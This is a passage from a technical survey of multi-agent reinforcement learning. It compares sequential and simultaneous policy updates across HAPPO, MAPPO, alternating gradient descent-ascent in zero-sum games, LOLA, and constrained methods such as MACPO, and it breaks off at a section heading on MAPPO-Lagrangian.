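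Le and Ta measured how variance grew in HAPPO on simulated robots, after scaling the advantages so that the first agent's had a standard deviation of 1. The highest variance was around 10 on a six-agent walking robot, around 100 on an eight-agent four-legged robot, and around a million on the 17-agent humanoid. The growth depended on the task as well as the number of agents, since another six-agent robot reached about 100.

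### A sequential method with lower variance

Le and Ta's method, published in June 2026, caps the product of earlier ratios at 1, so earlier updates can reduce a sample's weight but never increase it. The variance of the weighted advantage cannot exceed the square of the largest advantage, no matter how many agents have updated.

The clipping also discards useful information. In the crate game, when A moves from 0.5 to 0.6, B's estimated benefit of lifting over waiting rises from 4.4 to 5.68 with full ratios, but only to 4.6 with clipped ratios. Le and Ta's improvement bound includes an extra penalty for this loss for each pair of agents, proportional to the product of their policy changes. Simultaneous updates with independent ratios need a penalty of the same form because they ignore the cross term entirely.

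Their convergence theorem concerns a policy drawn at random from K iterations. For N agents with b actions each, it states that no agent could gain more than about

2 · max|A| · √(2N · ln b) / ((1 − γ)√K)

by changing its policy alone. With ten agents, five actions, γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, bringing this down to 1 takes about 1.3 million iterations. The step size in the proof then limits each policy change to a total variation of about 0.0001.

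The published proof supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem states. It compares the team's average return over all K iterations with what an agent would have earned by following one fixed policy throughout. Suppose two agents earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and play each of the four combinations of actions once. They average 0.5, and neither could have done better by sticking to one action. But in two of the four iterations, either agent could have gained 1 by switching, so those joint policies are not close to a Nash equilibrium. The proof also assumes exact advantages, so it does not cover the sampling noise that the clipping is meant to reduce. Le and Ta leave a sample-based analysis to future work.

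The tests give more direct support. Le and Ta applied the clipping to both HAPPO and HATRPO and ran at least three training runs per task. The clipped HATRPO beat the original on all nine robot tasks and all three StarCraft maps. The clipped HAPPO did best overall on the robot tasks and on two of the StarCraft maps. On the third map, which has 27 agents, the clipped HAPPO avoided the original's instability, but MAPPO did slightly better than both. MAPPO doesn't multiply ratios, so it avoids this source of variance.

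Le and Ta also reduced the number of simulations running in parallel, which makes the estimates noisier. The clipped HAPPO beat the original on five of six robot tasks with half the usual number of simulations, and on four with a quarter. Le and Ta acknowledge that high variance does not always harm training and may sometimes help agents explore.

### What the benchmarks compare

In many experiments that compare sequential methods with MAPPO, the methods also differ in whether the agents share one neural network. The win rates below are averages over the maps in each study.

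| Study and test | MAPPO's policies | Sequential methods' policies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuba and colleagues, three StarCraft maps | Shared | Separate | All methods reached 100% |
| Kuba and colleagues, simulated robots | Shared | Separate | HATRPO and HAPPO ahead |
| Wang and colleagues, nine StarCraft maps | Shared | Shared | MAPPO 88.7%, HAPPO 81.9%, A2PO 96.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues, ten StarCraft maps | Shared | Separate | MAPPO 88.3%, HAPPO 84.2%, HATRPO 89.2% |
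| Zhong and colleagues, robot hands | Separate | Separate | HAPPO ahead of MAPPO |
| Le and Ta, three StarCraft maps | Separate | Separate | Clipped HAPPO best on two, MAPPO on one |

Kuba and colleagues concluded that their StarCraft maps were too easy to reveal differences between the methods. Their stronger evidence comes from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots in which each agent controls a different part of the body. HATRPO and HAPPO led on every task they tested, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. But MAPPO used one shared policy for dissimilar body parts, while HATRPO and HAPPO used a separate policy for each part. Their lead could come from the separate policies, the sequential updates, or both.

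When Wang and colleagues used parameter sharing for every method in StarCraft, HAPPO did worse than MAPPO. Two maps account for the difference. HAPPO won 51.6% of games on MMM2, compared with 90.6% for MAPPO, and 37.5% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, compared with 82.8%. On the other seven maps, HAPPO averaged 92.6% and MAPPO 89.3%.

Both difficult maps mix different types of unit, and sharing one network among the units breaks HAPPO's assumption of separate policies. In Le and Ta's tests with shared parameters, HAPPO had the most variable results of the four methods, and some of its runs on MMM2 failed to converge. When Zhong and colleagues gave HAPPO separate policies, its win rate on that map was 88.8%. Parameter sharing is therefore a more likely explanation for the collapse than sequential updating, although the studies also used different code and settings.

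A2PO did well even with shared parameters, but it changes more than the update order. It also corrects for stale data, clips the product of the agents' ratios and chooses which agent updates next. In its shared version, agents take turns after each pass over the data instead of each finishing all its passes before the next one starts. CoPPO, which updates all agents simultaneously, averaged 90.5% on the same maps, ahead of MAPPO and HAPPO.

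The comparison by Zhong and colleagues covers six benchmarks. In SMACv2, a more random version of the StarCraft tests, MAPPO, the simultaneous method, averaged 43.4% over five maps, slightly higher than HATRPO (40.9%) and HAPPO (40.4%). QMIX, which learns action values instead of policies directly, did best with 45.6%. HAPPO's average scores were higher than MAPPO's on all five football exercises, by 0.5 to 10.8 percentage points. On the 17-agent humanoid, HAPPO learned to walk and MAPPO learned nothing useful. MAPPO used shared parameters in all of these tests.

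### Which experiments isolate update order?

The cleanest comparison is between HAPPO and MAPPO with separate policies for each agent. Both methods then train each agent on the same batch, and the agent's objective differs only in that HAPPO includes the product of the earlier agents' ratios. Without that product, the order of the updates would have no effect.

Three sets of experiments come close to this design:

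- Zhong and colleagues trained both methods with separate policies on three tasks for a pair of robot hands. HAPPO earned the highest return on all three, but MAPPO ran on its original code instead of theirs.
- Le and Ta ran both methods with separate policies in one software library. They took the settings from earlier papers and the library's tuned configurations, so the settings were not identical.
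- Wang and colleagues used separate policies for robots and football. They built every method on MAPPO's code and searched over the same small set of settings.

In Wang and colleagues' five-a-side football test, HAPPO averaged 2.68 goals (standard deviation 0.86) and MAPPO averaged 1.95 (standard deviation 1.17), a modest difference given the spread. CoPPO, which updates agents simultaneously, averaged 4.42, and A2PO averaged 9.01. How a method uses information about the other agents' changes therefore seems to matter more than whether the agents take turns updating.

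Wang and colleagues also tested A2PO's correction for stale data in other methods. Adding it to HAPPO improved the results significantly, but a similar correction did not generally improve MAPPO or CoPPO. A2PO still beat the corrected HAPPO, which they attribute to A2PO's clipping of the joint ratio.

The evidence on random ordering is mixed. Zhong and colleagues concluded from their HAPPO tests that random ordering and separate parameters are both crucial. Le and Ta found little difference between fixed and random orders for HAPPO on two robots, including the 17-agent humanoid.

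Liu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HCPO*, combine sequential updates with a "conductor" that picks an instruction for the whole team, such as an attacking or defensive formation in football. They prove monotonic improvement for the team with a central conductor and report better results than existing methods on StarCraft, simulated robots and simple navigation tasks. After training, each agent instead uses its own local conductor, which has learned to imitate the central one. A central conductor gives every agent the same formation, but two local conductors choosing independently between two formations with equal probability would agree only half of the time. The proof therefore does not automatically apply to agents using local conductors. The gains could also come from the richer policies that the conductor allows, so these results do not isolate the effect of update order either.

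### How often does the return fall?

The benchmark studies by Kuba and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues, and Le and Ta mainly report learning curves and final scores. Their main results do not include how often the return fell from one iteration to the next, so they are not a direct test of monotonic improvement.

Zhong and colleagues treat the steady learning curves of HAPPO and HATRPO on StarCraft as a demonstration of monotonic improvement, and contrast them with large swings in the other methods' curves on two maps. But they attribute fluctuations in HATRPO's own curves on simple navigation tasks to randomness in the test environments. It is impossible to tell from a learning curve alone whether a dip is due to such noise or to a real fall in the return.

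Detecting a small fall in success rate would take many games. Zhong and colleagues score their football policies over 100 games. If the true success rate is 90%, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. For a real fall of one percentage point to equal two standard errors, each policy would need roughly 7,200 games.

HAPPO was unstable with 27 agents and had failed runs on MMM2, which shows that a sequential method can train badly when it departs from the theorem's assumptions.

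### Running time

Agents that update in turn cannot all compute their updates in parallel. Wang and colleagues recorded each method's total training time and how much of it was spent on updates, shown here in brackets.

| Task | Agents | MAPPO | HAPPO | A2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 4 | 6h 42m (0h 26m) | 7h 29m (1h 24m) | 7h 2m (1h 28m) |
| Five-a-side football | 4 | 34h 46m (1h 59m) | 39h 26m (7h 32m) | 37h 26m (7h 24m) |
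| StarCraft, 3s5z | 8 | 3h 29m (0h 26m) | 3h 49m (0h 42m) | 4h 32m (0h 51m) |
| Humanoid | 17 | 12h 9m (2h 3m) | 16h 55m (5h 53m) | 19h 25m (7h 26m) |
| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 13h 23m (4h 52m) | 16h 2m (7h 42m) | 15h 53m (7h 46m) |

HAPPO's updates took between 1.6 and 3.8 times as long as MAPPO's, but its total training time was only 10% to 39% longer because data collection took up most of the time. On the humanoid, CoPPO took 17 hours and 7 minutes, five hours longer than MAPPO, even though its updates were just as fast. The extra time went on data collection, so update order cannot explain it.

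Zhong and colleagues conclude that the extra computation need not be a concern, but this depends on how quickly the simulator runs. When data collection is slow, as in these football games, even a fourfold increase in update time has little effect on the total time. When a simulator runs thousands of copies of a task in parallel, updates take up a larger share of the time, so taking turns slows training more. In the 12-robot warehouse task that Matsunaga and colleagues used, HAPPO took about five times as long as MAPPO.

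## What changes when the agents' goals conflict?

The improvement guarantees discussed so far require all agents to be trying to raise the same quantity. When agents have separate returns, an update that raises one agent's return can lower another's. In a two-agent zero-sum game, the returns always add up to zero, so they can't both rise at once. Learning can still succeed by approaching a Nash equilibrium, but no agent's return has to rise along the way.

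### The xy game

When the agents in the product game have opposite goals, player 1 chooses x to minimize xy, and player 2 chooses y to maximize it. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0, because if either player chooses a nonzero number, the other can gain without limit.

Both players follow exact gradients with learning rate η. A simultaneous update is

x_new = x − η·y and y_new = y + η·x

The squared distance from the equilibrium is then

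x_new² + y_new² = x² − 2ηxy + η²y² + y² + 2ηxy + η²x² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The two terms in ηxy cancel because the players have opposing goals. The η² terms remain, so every update moves the players further away. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per update. After 1,000 updates, it is about 21,000 times as large, and the distance itself is about 145 times as large.

Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. With η = 0.01, the players need 10,000 updates to turn through the same angle, and the squared distance still grows 2.7-fold. In a cooperative team, small simultaneous steps are safe because the gradient terms outweigh the cross terms. Here the players' combined step is at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so it makes no first-order progress towards the equilibrium and always ends farther from it.

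No function has (−y, x) as its gradient, so the players are not jointly performing gradient ascent on any function. In a gradient, the derivative of the first component with respect to y must equal the derivative of the second with respect to x, but here they are −1 and +1.

### What taking turns preserves

Now let player 1 update first and player 2 respond to the new x, so that y_new = y + η·x_new. The quantity

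x² + y² − η·x·y

then never changes. Substituting the updates shows that its old and new values both equal x_new² + y² + η·x_new·y. The players therefore stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium. If they start at (1, 0) with η = 0.1, their distance from it always stays between 0.976 and 1.026.

Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, prove the general version for two players who can choose any vectors and have the payoff x·Ay. (Their cross term is positive because the maximiser moves first.) The players stay within a bounded region if √(η₁η₂) is below 2/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix A can stretch a vector. The theorem also allows equality, but its bound then places no limit on the players. For example, in the xy game with η = 2, players who start at (1, 0) move to (1, 2), (−3,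 −4) and (5, 6), and continue outward.

Alternating updates also preserve area, because each player's turn slides points parallel to one axis, which changes a region's shape but not its size. A simultaneous update instead multiplies the area by 1 + η². An update that preserves area cannot draw a whole region of starting points into one equilibrium. Bailey and colleagues show that under alternation, almost every starting point keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began.

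The average of the players' choices does converge. Each of player 2's updates adds η·x_new to y, so the sum of all the x values over T updates is (y_final − y_start)/η, and the average is

(y_final − y_start) / (ηT)

Since y stays bounded, the average of x shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and the same argument works for y. Simultaneous updates obey an almost identical formula, but there y_final grows exponentially. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove both results. For η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), 1,000 updates give:

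| Updates | Distance of the final point from equilibrium | Distance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 145 | 1.44 |
| Alternating | 0.98 | 0.005 |

Convergence of the average policy helps in computing an equilibrium, but it is less useful when the agents must act on their current policies, which keep cycling.

Alternation also limits a player's regret, which is how much more the player could have earned by using one fixed strategy throughout. Bailey and colleagues prove that a player who starts at x₀ and uses step size η has regret of at most ‖u − x₀‖²/η against any fixed strategy u, no matter how long the game lasts or how the opponent updates. Their measure of regret counts each of the opponent's strategies twice, once against the player's strategy before the player updates and once against the updated strategy. The proof requires the payoff to be linear in the player's own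 strategy, but the game does not have to be zero-sum.

### When simultaneous steps converge too

The xy game is a borderline case because neither player has a reason to stay near zero except the other's choices. Suppose that each player also pays a small penalty for large numbers, so that player 1 minimises and player 2 maximises

0.05x² + xy − 0.05y²

Simultaneous updates now multiply the squared distance by (1 − 0.1η)² + η². This factor is 0.9901 at η = 0.1, so the players converge, but 1.0004 at η = 0.2, so they diverge. At the best step size, the distance shrinks by about 0.5% per update. Alternating updates converge with much larger steps, and at η = 0.5 the distance shrinks by about 5% per round in the long run.

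*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that this gap holds across smooth zero-sum games in which each player's own objective curves by at least some minimum amount. Let κ be the largest curvature in the game, including the coupling between the players, divided by that minimum. In the example, κ is 10. Near the equilibrium, the number of updates needed grows in proportion to κ for alternating steps and to κ² for simultaneous steps.

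### Players who choose probabilities

In most games the players choose probabilities, so after each gradient step the algorithm moves a player's strategy to the nearest valid set of probabilities. This prevents the strategies from diverging, but it breaks the exact conservation law.

Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, published a convergence theorem for this setting in October 2025. They measure progress by the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best reply. The gap is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. The theorem requires an interior equilibrium, in which both players use every action with positive probability, and a constant step size no larger than the smallest of those probabilities divided by ‖A‖. The duality gap of the average strategies after T rounds is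 then at most

(9 + 4η‖A‖) / (ηT)

In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, the smallest probability is 1/3 and ‖A‖ is √3. The largest allowed step is therefore about 0.19, and the gap is at most 54/T. The proof uses an energy similar to the conserved quantity in the xy game. This energy falls when the strategies hit the edge of the valid region and stays constant while they cycle inside it.

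Many games have no interior equilibrium, because some actions are never worth using. For these games, the 2025 theorem applies only if the players start close enough to an equilibrium. To test whether the rate might hold more widely, Nan and colleagues searched numerically for the worst case. For each T from 5 to 50, they computed the largest possible gap over all games of a given scale, then looked for the step size that made it smallest. The worst gap approached a 1/T rate with alternating steps, while simultaneous steps appeared limited to 1/√T.

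In September 2026, Nan, Kroer and colleagues proved in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* that, for every finite two-player zero-sum matrix game and any starting point, the gap after T rounds with step size η is at most 15/(2ηT). They checked the proof in Lean, a proof language. The step size can be at most δ/(2√2·L), where L is at least ‖A‖. The constant δ is small if the equilibrium uses some action very rarely, or if an unused action is almost as good as the ones in use. If δ is 0.001 and L is 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 212,000 rounds at the largest allowed step size.

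| Result for the average strategies | Conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating steps reach a 1/T rate | Interior equilibrium, small constant step | Proof (2025) |
| Alternating steps reach a 1/T rate | Any finite matrix game, start near an equilibrium | Proof (2025) |
| Alternating steps reach a 1/T rate | Any finite matrix game, any start, step limited by δ | Computer-checked proof (2026) |
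| Alternating steps reach a 1/T rate | More general bounded strategy sets | Numerical search, T = 5 to 50 |
| Simultaneous steps reach a 1/√T rate | Step size that decreases over time or depends on T | Proof (earlier work) |
| Simultaneous steps can do no better than 1/√T | Best step size found | Numerical search |

The current strategies may still fail to converge. The 2026 paper gives a game with two actions per player in which the duality gap of these strategies stays above a fixed level, whatever the step size.

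With a different learning rule, alternation can make the current strategies converge as well. Regret matching, a method used in several strong poker programs, chooses each action with probability proportional to how much the player regrets not having used it before. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study a version that adds half of the latest regrets as a forecast of the next ones. They prove that players who alternate updates converge to a single Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum matrix games. They also construct a game in which players who update simultaneously, with the same rule and starting point, never approach an equilibrium. Because only the update schedule differs, this comparison isolates the schedule's effect more cleanly than the cooperative benchmarks do.

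But alternation does not speed up every learning rule. In fictitious play, each player makes a best reply to the average of the opponent's past actions. Nan and colleagues cite a proof by Lazarsfeld and colleagues that alternating fictitious play cannot guarantee a rate faster than 1/√T.

### Potential games

Agents with separate returns can still increase a common quantity, such as the potential in the Markov potential games that Ding and colleagues study. The gradient of each agent's return with respect to its own policy equals the gradient of the potential with respect to that policy, so small simultaneous steps raise the potential just as they raise a shared return.

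A rising potential does not mean that anyone is better off. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0.

| | Player 1's return | Player 2's return | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only player 1 defects | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |

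Learning raises the potential from 0 to 3 but lowers each player's return from 3 to 1, so convergence to an equilibrium here does not mean that the agents do better.

General two-player games have guarantees for a weaker kind of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium. In it, an outside party draws a joint action at random, and neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action instead. *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (2026) gives an alternating learning rule that, after T rounds, comes within a constant times (log d)/T of such an equilibrium, where d is the larger of the two players' action counts. This does not imply that the players' separate strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

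### Linear-quadratic games

In linear-quadratic games, a standard model in control engineering, the state changes linearly with the agents' actions, and each agent tries to minimize a cost that is quadratic in the state and the actions. With a single agent, policy gradients find the best policy under standard conditions. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) showed in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* that this guarantee does not extend to several agents. They gave conditions under which gradient learners fail to converge to the Nash equilibrium from almost every starting point, even those close to it. In simulations of such games, the agents' policies settled into cycles, and the average policies over a cycle were not an equilibrium either.

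*Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Handwerker, Thömmes and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that uses policy iteration instead of gradients. Each agent computes its cost under the current policies and then switches to an improved policy. A monotonicity argument proves that this converges for a single agent. The argument doesn't apply to several agents, because their equilibrium is a point where no agent's improvement step changes its policy, not the optimum of a single function.

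The convergence proof applies only near an equilibrium, and only if each full round of updates shrinks small errors. The agents must also know the system's dynamics exactly and start from policies that keep the system stable. Sequential updates then preserve stability at every step, even if the policies do not converge.

With two agents, sequential and simultaneous updates either both shrink small errors or both enlarge them. When both converge, one sequential round achieves as much as two simultaneous rounds. With three or more agents, the order itself can decide the outcome. Handwerker and colleagues give a three-agent game in which small errors change by these factors per round in the long run (the simultaneous figure follows from the matrix in their proof):

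| Update order | Factor per round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.30 | Converges |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2.00 | Diverges |
| All together | 1.36 | Diverges |

Taking turns in the wrong order is therefore worse than updating simultaneously. The orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 have the same factor because they are the same cycle started with a different agent. With two agents, order cannot affect convergence, since 1, 2 and 2, 1 are the same cycle.

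In a second three-agent game, the researchers gradually increased the random noise. Simultaneous updates stopped converging first, at about 4.6 times the original level. One sequential order stopped converging at about 5.7 times, and the other still converged at the highest level they tested.

### Learning at different speeds

Giving one player a fixed higher learning rate does not stop the players in the xy game from chasing each other in circles. Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, show that only the product of the two learning rates matters for convergence. With rates a and b, every simultaneous update multiplies x²/a + y²/b by 1 + ab. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) likewise notes that simultaneous steps are unstable for every pair of positive constant step sizes.

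A learning rate that changes during training can work. In *Multiagent Learning Using a Variable Learning Rate*, Bowling and Veloso (2002) proposed the WoLF ("win or learn fast") principle, under which a player learns slowly when it is winning and quickly otherwise. A player is winning if its current strategy earns more against the opponent's current strategy than its equilibrium strategy would.

In the xy game, the equilibrium strategy always earns 0, so player 1 is winning when xy is negative and player 2 is winning when it is positive. Suppose the fast rate is four times the slow rate and the steps are very small. Just after the players leave (1, 0), x and y are both positive, so player 1 is losing and x falls quickly while y rises slowly. The players reach (0, 0.5) instead of the (0, 1) they would reach with equal rates. Player 2 then starts losing, the rates swap, and the next quarter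 turn ends at (−0.25, 0). Each quarter turn multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by the square root of the slow rate divided by the fast rate, which is one half in this example.

Bowling and Veloso proved that when both players use the rule, their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games with two players and two actions each, in the limit of infinitely small steps. Each player must know an equilibrium strategy to tell whether it is winning. The proof does not cover the practical version of the rule, which instead compares the player's current policy with its average past policy.

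A fixed difference in speed can also work when strategies have limits. Suppose x and y must stay between −1 and 1, and y learns 1,000 times faster. When x is clearly positive, y quickly reaches 1 and pushes x back down, and when x is clearly negative, y quickly reaches −1 and pushes x back up. With small enough steps, x ends up within about 0.03 of zero, while y keeps swinging between its limits. Without limits, y has no best reply to settle on, so this correction doesn't occur.

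Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result of this kind for two-player zero-sum Markov games. Both players update after every episode and observe only the states and their own actions and rewards. One player must learn much more slowly than the other, both must keep exploring, and the game must have some chance of ending at every step. On average, the slow player's policies then perform nearly as well as an equilibrium policy, even against a best-responding opponent. As in the example, the guarantee does not cover the fast player or the slow player's final policy.

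### Anticipating the other agent's update

When players take turns updating, one can respond to an update the other has already made. A player can also predict the other's update and respond in advance, which works even if both update simultaneously.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced this idea for learning agents in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA. Each agent assumes that the other is about to take an ordinary gradient step of size α. It then adds a term to its own gradient for how its choice will influence that step. In the xy game, player 1 knows that a larger x will make player 2 raise y by more, which would hurt player 1. Its update therefore gains a pull towards zero:

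x_new = x − η(y + αx) and y_new = y + η(x − αy)

Ordinary players would make these same updates if the game penalized large numbers, as in the earlier example. With η = α = 0.1, every simultaneous update multiplies the squared distance by 0.9901. After 1,000 updates, the squared distance has shrunk about 21,000-fold, almost exactly as much as it grew without anticipation.

When α equals η, the formula also matches extrapolation, a much older method in which both players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, and then apply those gradients from their starting point. Gidel and colleagues prove that extrapolation shrinks the squared distance by a factor of 1 − η² + η⁴ in this game whenever η is below 1. The two methods differ when the goals do not directly conflict, because a LOLA agent tries to influence what the other agent learns. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents mostly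 learned to cooperate by reciprocating, while ordinary gradient learners mostly defected.

Alternating updates can still help players that use optimistic gradient descent, which predicts the next gradient from the last two. Zhang and Yu show that, with equal learning rates in unconstrained bilinear games, every setting that converges with simultaneous updates also converges with alternating updates, and some settings converge only with alternating updates. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, never makes simultaneous updates converge in these games. It can make alternating updates converge, but only if at least one player's momentum is negative, so that each of that player's steps partly reverses the last.

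LOLA has no general convergence guarantee. Each agent needs to know or estimate the other's objective and policy, and it assumes that the other does not look ahead. If both use LOLA, this assumption is wrong for both. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) shows the harm this can do in a game where player 1 chooses x to minimise (x + y)² − 2x and player 2 chooses y to minimise (x + y)² − 2y. Ordinary gradient learners settle where x + y = 1, and if they choose equal numbers, each has a loss of 0. LOLA agents with α = 0.1 settle where x + y = 1.25, because each chooses a higher number on the assumption that the other will respond with a lower one. With equal numbers, each then has a loss of 0.31, and either could reduce its loss by choosing a lower number. The paper's method, stable opponent shaping, reduces the anticipation term when it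 conflicts with the ordinary gradient. Convergence is guaranteed only for starting points near a stable equilibrium and sufficiently small steps.

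## Do safety limits hold while several agents are learning?

Agents that share a reward can still get in each other's way if they must also stay within a limit. A team of delivery robots may have to keep collisions rare, or a group of machines may draw on one power supply. A constrained Markov game adds such limits to a Markov game. Each joint policy has an expected cost, J_c, which is the expected discounted sum of penalties, and the agents maximise

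J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. There may be several costs, each with its own limit. A joint policy that meets every limit is feasible, and the gap between the limit and the current cost is the slack. A constrained Nash equilibrium is a feasible joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing alone without breaking a limit.

It may be enough for the final policy to be feasible if the agents train in a simulator, but when they learn on real machines, the feasibility of every policy they run during training matters.

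### Two agents and one budget

Suppose two agents each draw 4 units from a shared budget of 10. The total is 8, so each agent sees 2 units of slack. The team receives a reward of 1 for each unit agent 1 draws and 3 for each unit agent 2 draws.

| How the agents use the slack | Agent 1 draws | Agent 2 draws | Total | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Both take it at once | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
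| Agent 1 goes first | 6 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Agent 2 goes first | 4 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| They split it equally in advance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

When both agents update at once, each assumes the other will stay at 4 and raises its own draw to 6, so the total reaches 12 and breaks the limit of 10. At the next update, each sees an excess of 2 and cuts its draw by 2, which brings the total back to 8. The total then alternates between 12 and 8. With n agents, the overshoot is n − 1 times the slack, which is the unused amount below the limit before the update.

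In the product game, simultaneous updates failed because of the cross term, which small steps make negligible. Here, the two increases in cost add up without a cross term, so the agents are safe only if their combined increase fits within the slack.

With sequential updates, the first agent takes all the slack, and the second stays within the limit because it sees that none is left. This outcome is hard to undo because once the total is 10, neither agent can draw more and neither gains by drawing less. Every division of the 10 units is therefore a constrained Nash equilibrium. The best one gives all 10 to agent 2, for a return of 30, but to reach it agent 1 would have to give up units first, which lowers the return until agent 2 takes them.

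Splitting the slack in advance makes simultaneous updates safe without favouring whoever goes first. But an agent may not be able to use all of its share. If agent 1 can use only half a unit more, the total stops at 9.5 until the agents divide the remaining slack again.

### How MACPO limits costs

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) combines sequential updates with limits on cost. Its algorithm, MACPO, handles the return as HATRPO does, using the same decomposition of the joint advantage.

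In this model, each agent has its own costs, which depend on the state and its own action. Other agents can affect these costs only later, by changing the state. For example, a car that runs a red light may endanger nobody at that moment but cause traffic that leads to hazards later. The budget game does not fit this model directly, because the total depends on both agents' actions at once.

MACPO relies on an upper bound for each cost of each agent i:

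J_i(new) ≤ J_i(old) + L_i + ν_i · (KL₁ + … + KLₙ)

The surrogate cost L_i is the predicted change in agent i's cost due to its own new policy. The constant ν_i has the same formula as C in the trust-region theorem but uses agent i's cost advantages. The KL terms cover every agent, so they allow for changes in the other agents' policies.

In each stage, the agents update in a random order, and each agent takes three steps:

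1. It calculates how far it can move, in KL divergence, without pushing the bound on any other agent's cost over its limit.
2. Within that distance, it finds the policies that also keep its own costs within their limits, after allowing for the KL terms of the agents that have already updated.
3. Among these, it chooses the policy with the highest surrogate return minus the usual KL penalty.

Gu and colleagues' theorem states that the return never falls and that every cost stays within its limit at every iteration. It assumes exact advantages, an exact solution to each agent's problem, and KL divergences measured at the worst state. It also needs a safe starting policy, because the proof relies on each agent being allowed to keep its old policy, which isn't possible if that policy already breaks a limit.

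### A gap in the cost bound

The bound leaves out part of the effect that agents have on one another. Suppose agent 2 can open a valve. If it does, agent 1 incurs a cost of 1 on the next step, whatever agent 1 does, and the episode ends. If γ = 0.9 and agent 2 opens the valve half the time, agent 1's expected cost is 0.45, below its limit of 0.5.

Now agent 2 raises its probability of opening the valve to 0.7, which raises agent 1's cost to 0.63. Agent 1's surrogate cost is zero because its policy has not changed, and its ν is zero because none of its actions affects its cost. The upper bound on its cost is therefore still 0.45.

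Agent 2's effect on the cost is proportional to its policy change, but the KL allowance grows only with the square of that change, so the allowance is too small when the change is small, even if ν is not zero. The proof applies the single-agent theorem to the whole team, which requires the cost advantage of the *joint* action, but it uses the advantage of agent i's action alone, averaged over the other agents' old policies.

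The following repair is not in the paper. The sequential bound on the return holds for any reward, including a cost with its sign reversed. This gives

J_c(new) ≤ J_c(old) + Σₘ [ Lₘ + ν · KLₘ ]

where Lₘ is now agent m's share of the joint surrogate cost, given the updates before it, and ν uses the largest joint cost advantage. Each agent adds its term to a running total and must keep that total within the limit. Keeping the old policy adds zero, so a team that starts safe always has a safe choice, and the return still cannot fall. In the valve example, this rule would stop agent 2 at a probability of about 0.511. The true cost reaches the limit at 0.556.

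This version also covers costs that depend on everyone's actions, such as the total in the budget game. Simultaneous updates can have a similar guarantee if the agents divide the slack in advance. For two agents, the earlier expansion of the product of ratios shows that it is enough for each agent to satisfy

Gᵢ + [ν + M/(1 − γ)] · KLᵢ ≤ half of the slack

Here Gᵢ is the predicted change in cost if the other agent keeps its old policy, and M is the largest absolute joint cost advantage.

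### The practical version of MACPO

With neural networks, MACPO makes the same approximations as HATRPO and also uses a linear approximation of each cost. Its line search shortens the step until, on the sampled data, the estimated return improves and the estimated costs are within their limits.

When no update within the trust region is feasible, the agent takes a recovery step, which ignores the return and moves in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. *TRIDENT* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes MACPO as keeping the old policy in this situation, but Gu and colleagues' pseudocode includes the recovery step. Their formula for this step covers agents with one cost each. A recovery step can lower the return, so the guarantee of monotonic improvement does not hold for a stage that uses one.

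As with the return, the theory would permit only tiny policy updates. With γ = 0.99 and cost advantages of up to 1, a slack of 0.2 allows a KL divergence of at most 0.000005. Gu and colleagues' experiments with simulated walking robots used an average KL limit of 0.0065, about 1,300 times as large.

The practical version also doesn't track how much slack remains after each agent's update. Each agent compares its own surrogate cost with the slack measured at the start of the stage. The pseudocode multiplies the reward advantages by the earlier agents' probability ratios but leaves the cost advantages unchanged. If all the agents share a cost, each can therefore use the full slack, even though they update in turn. In the budget game, this rule would again lead to a total of 12. Updating in turn protects a shared limit only if each agent's calculation includes what the others have already used.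 *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes a version of MACPO for shared costs in which the estimates do account for earlier updates.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian and the lagging penalty

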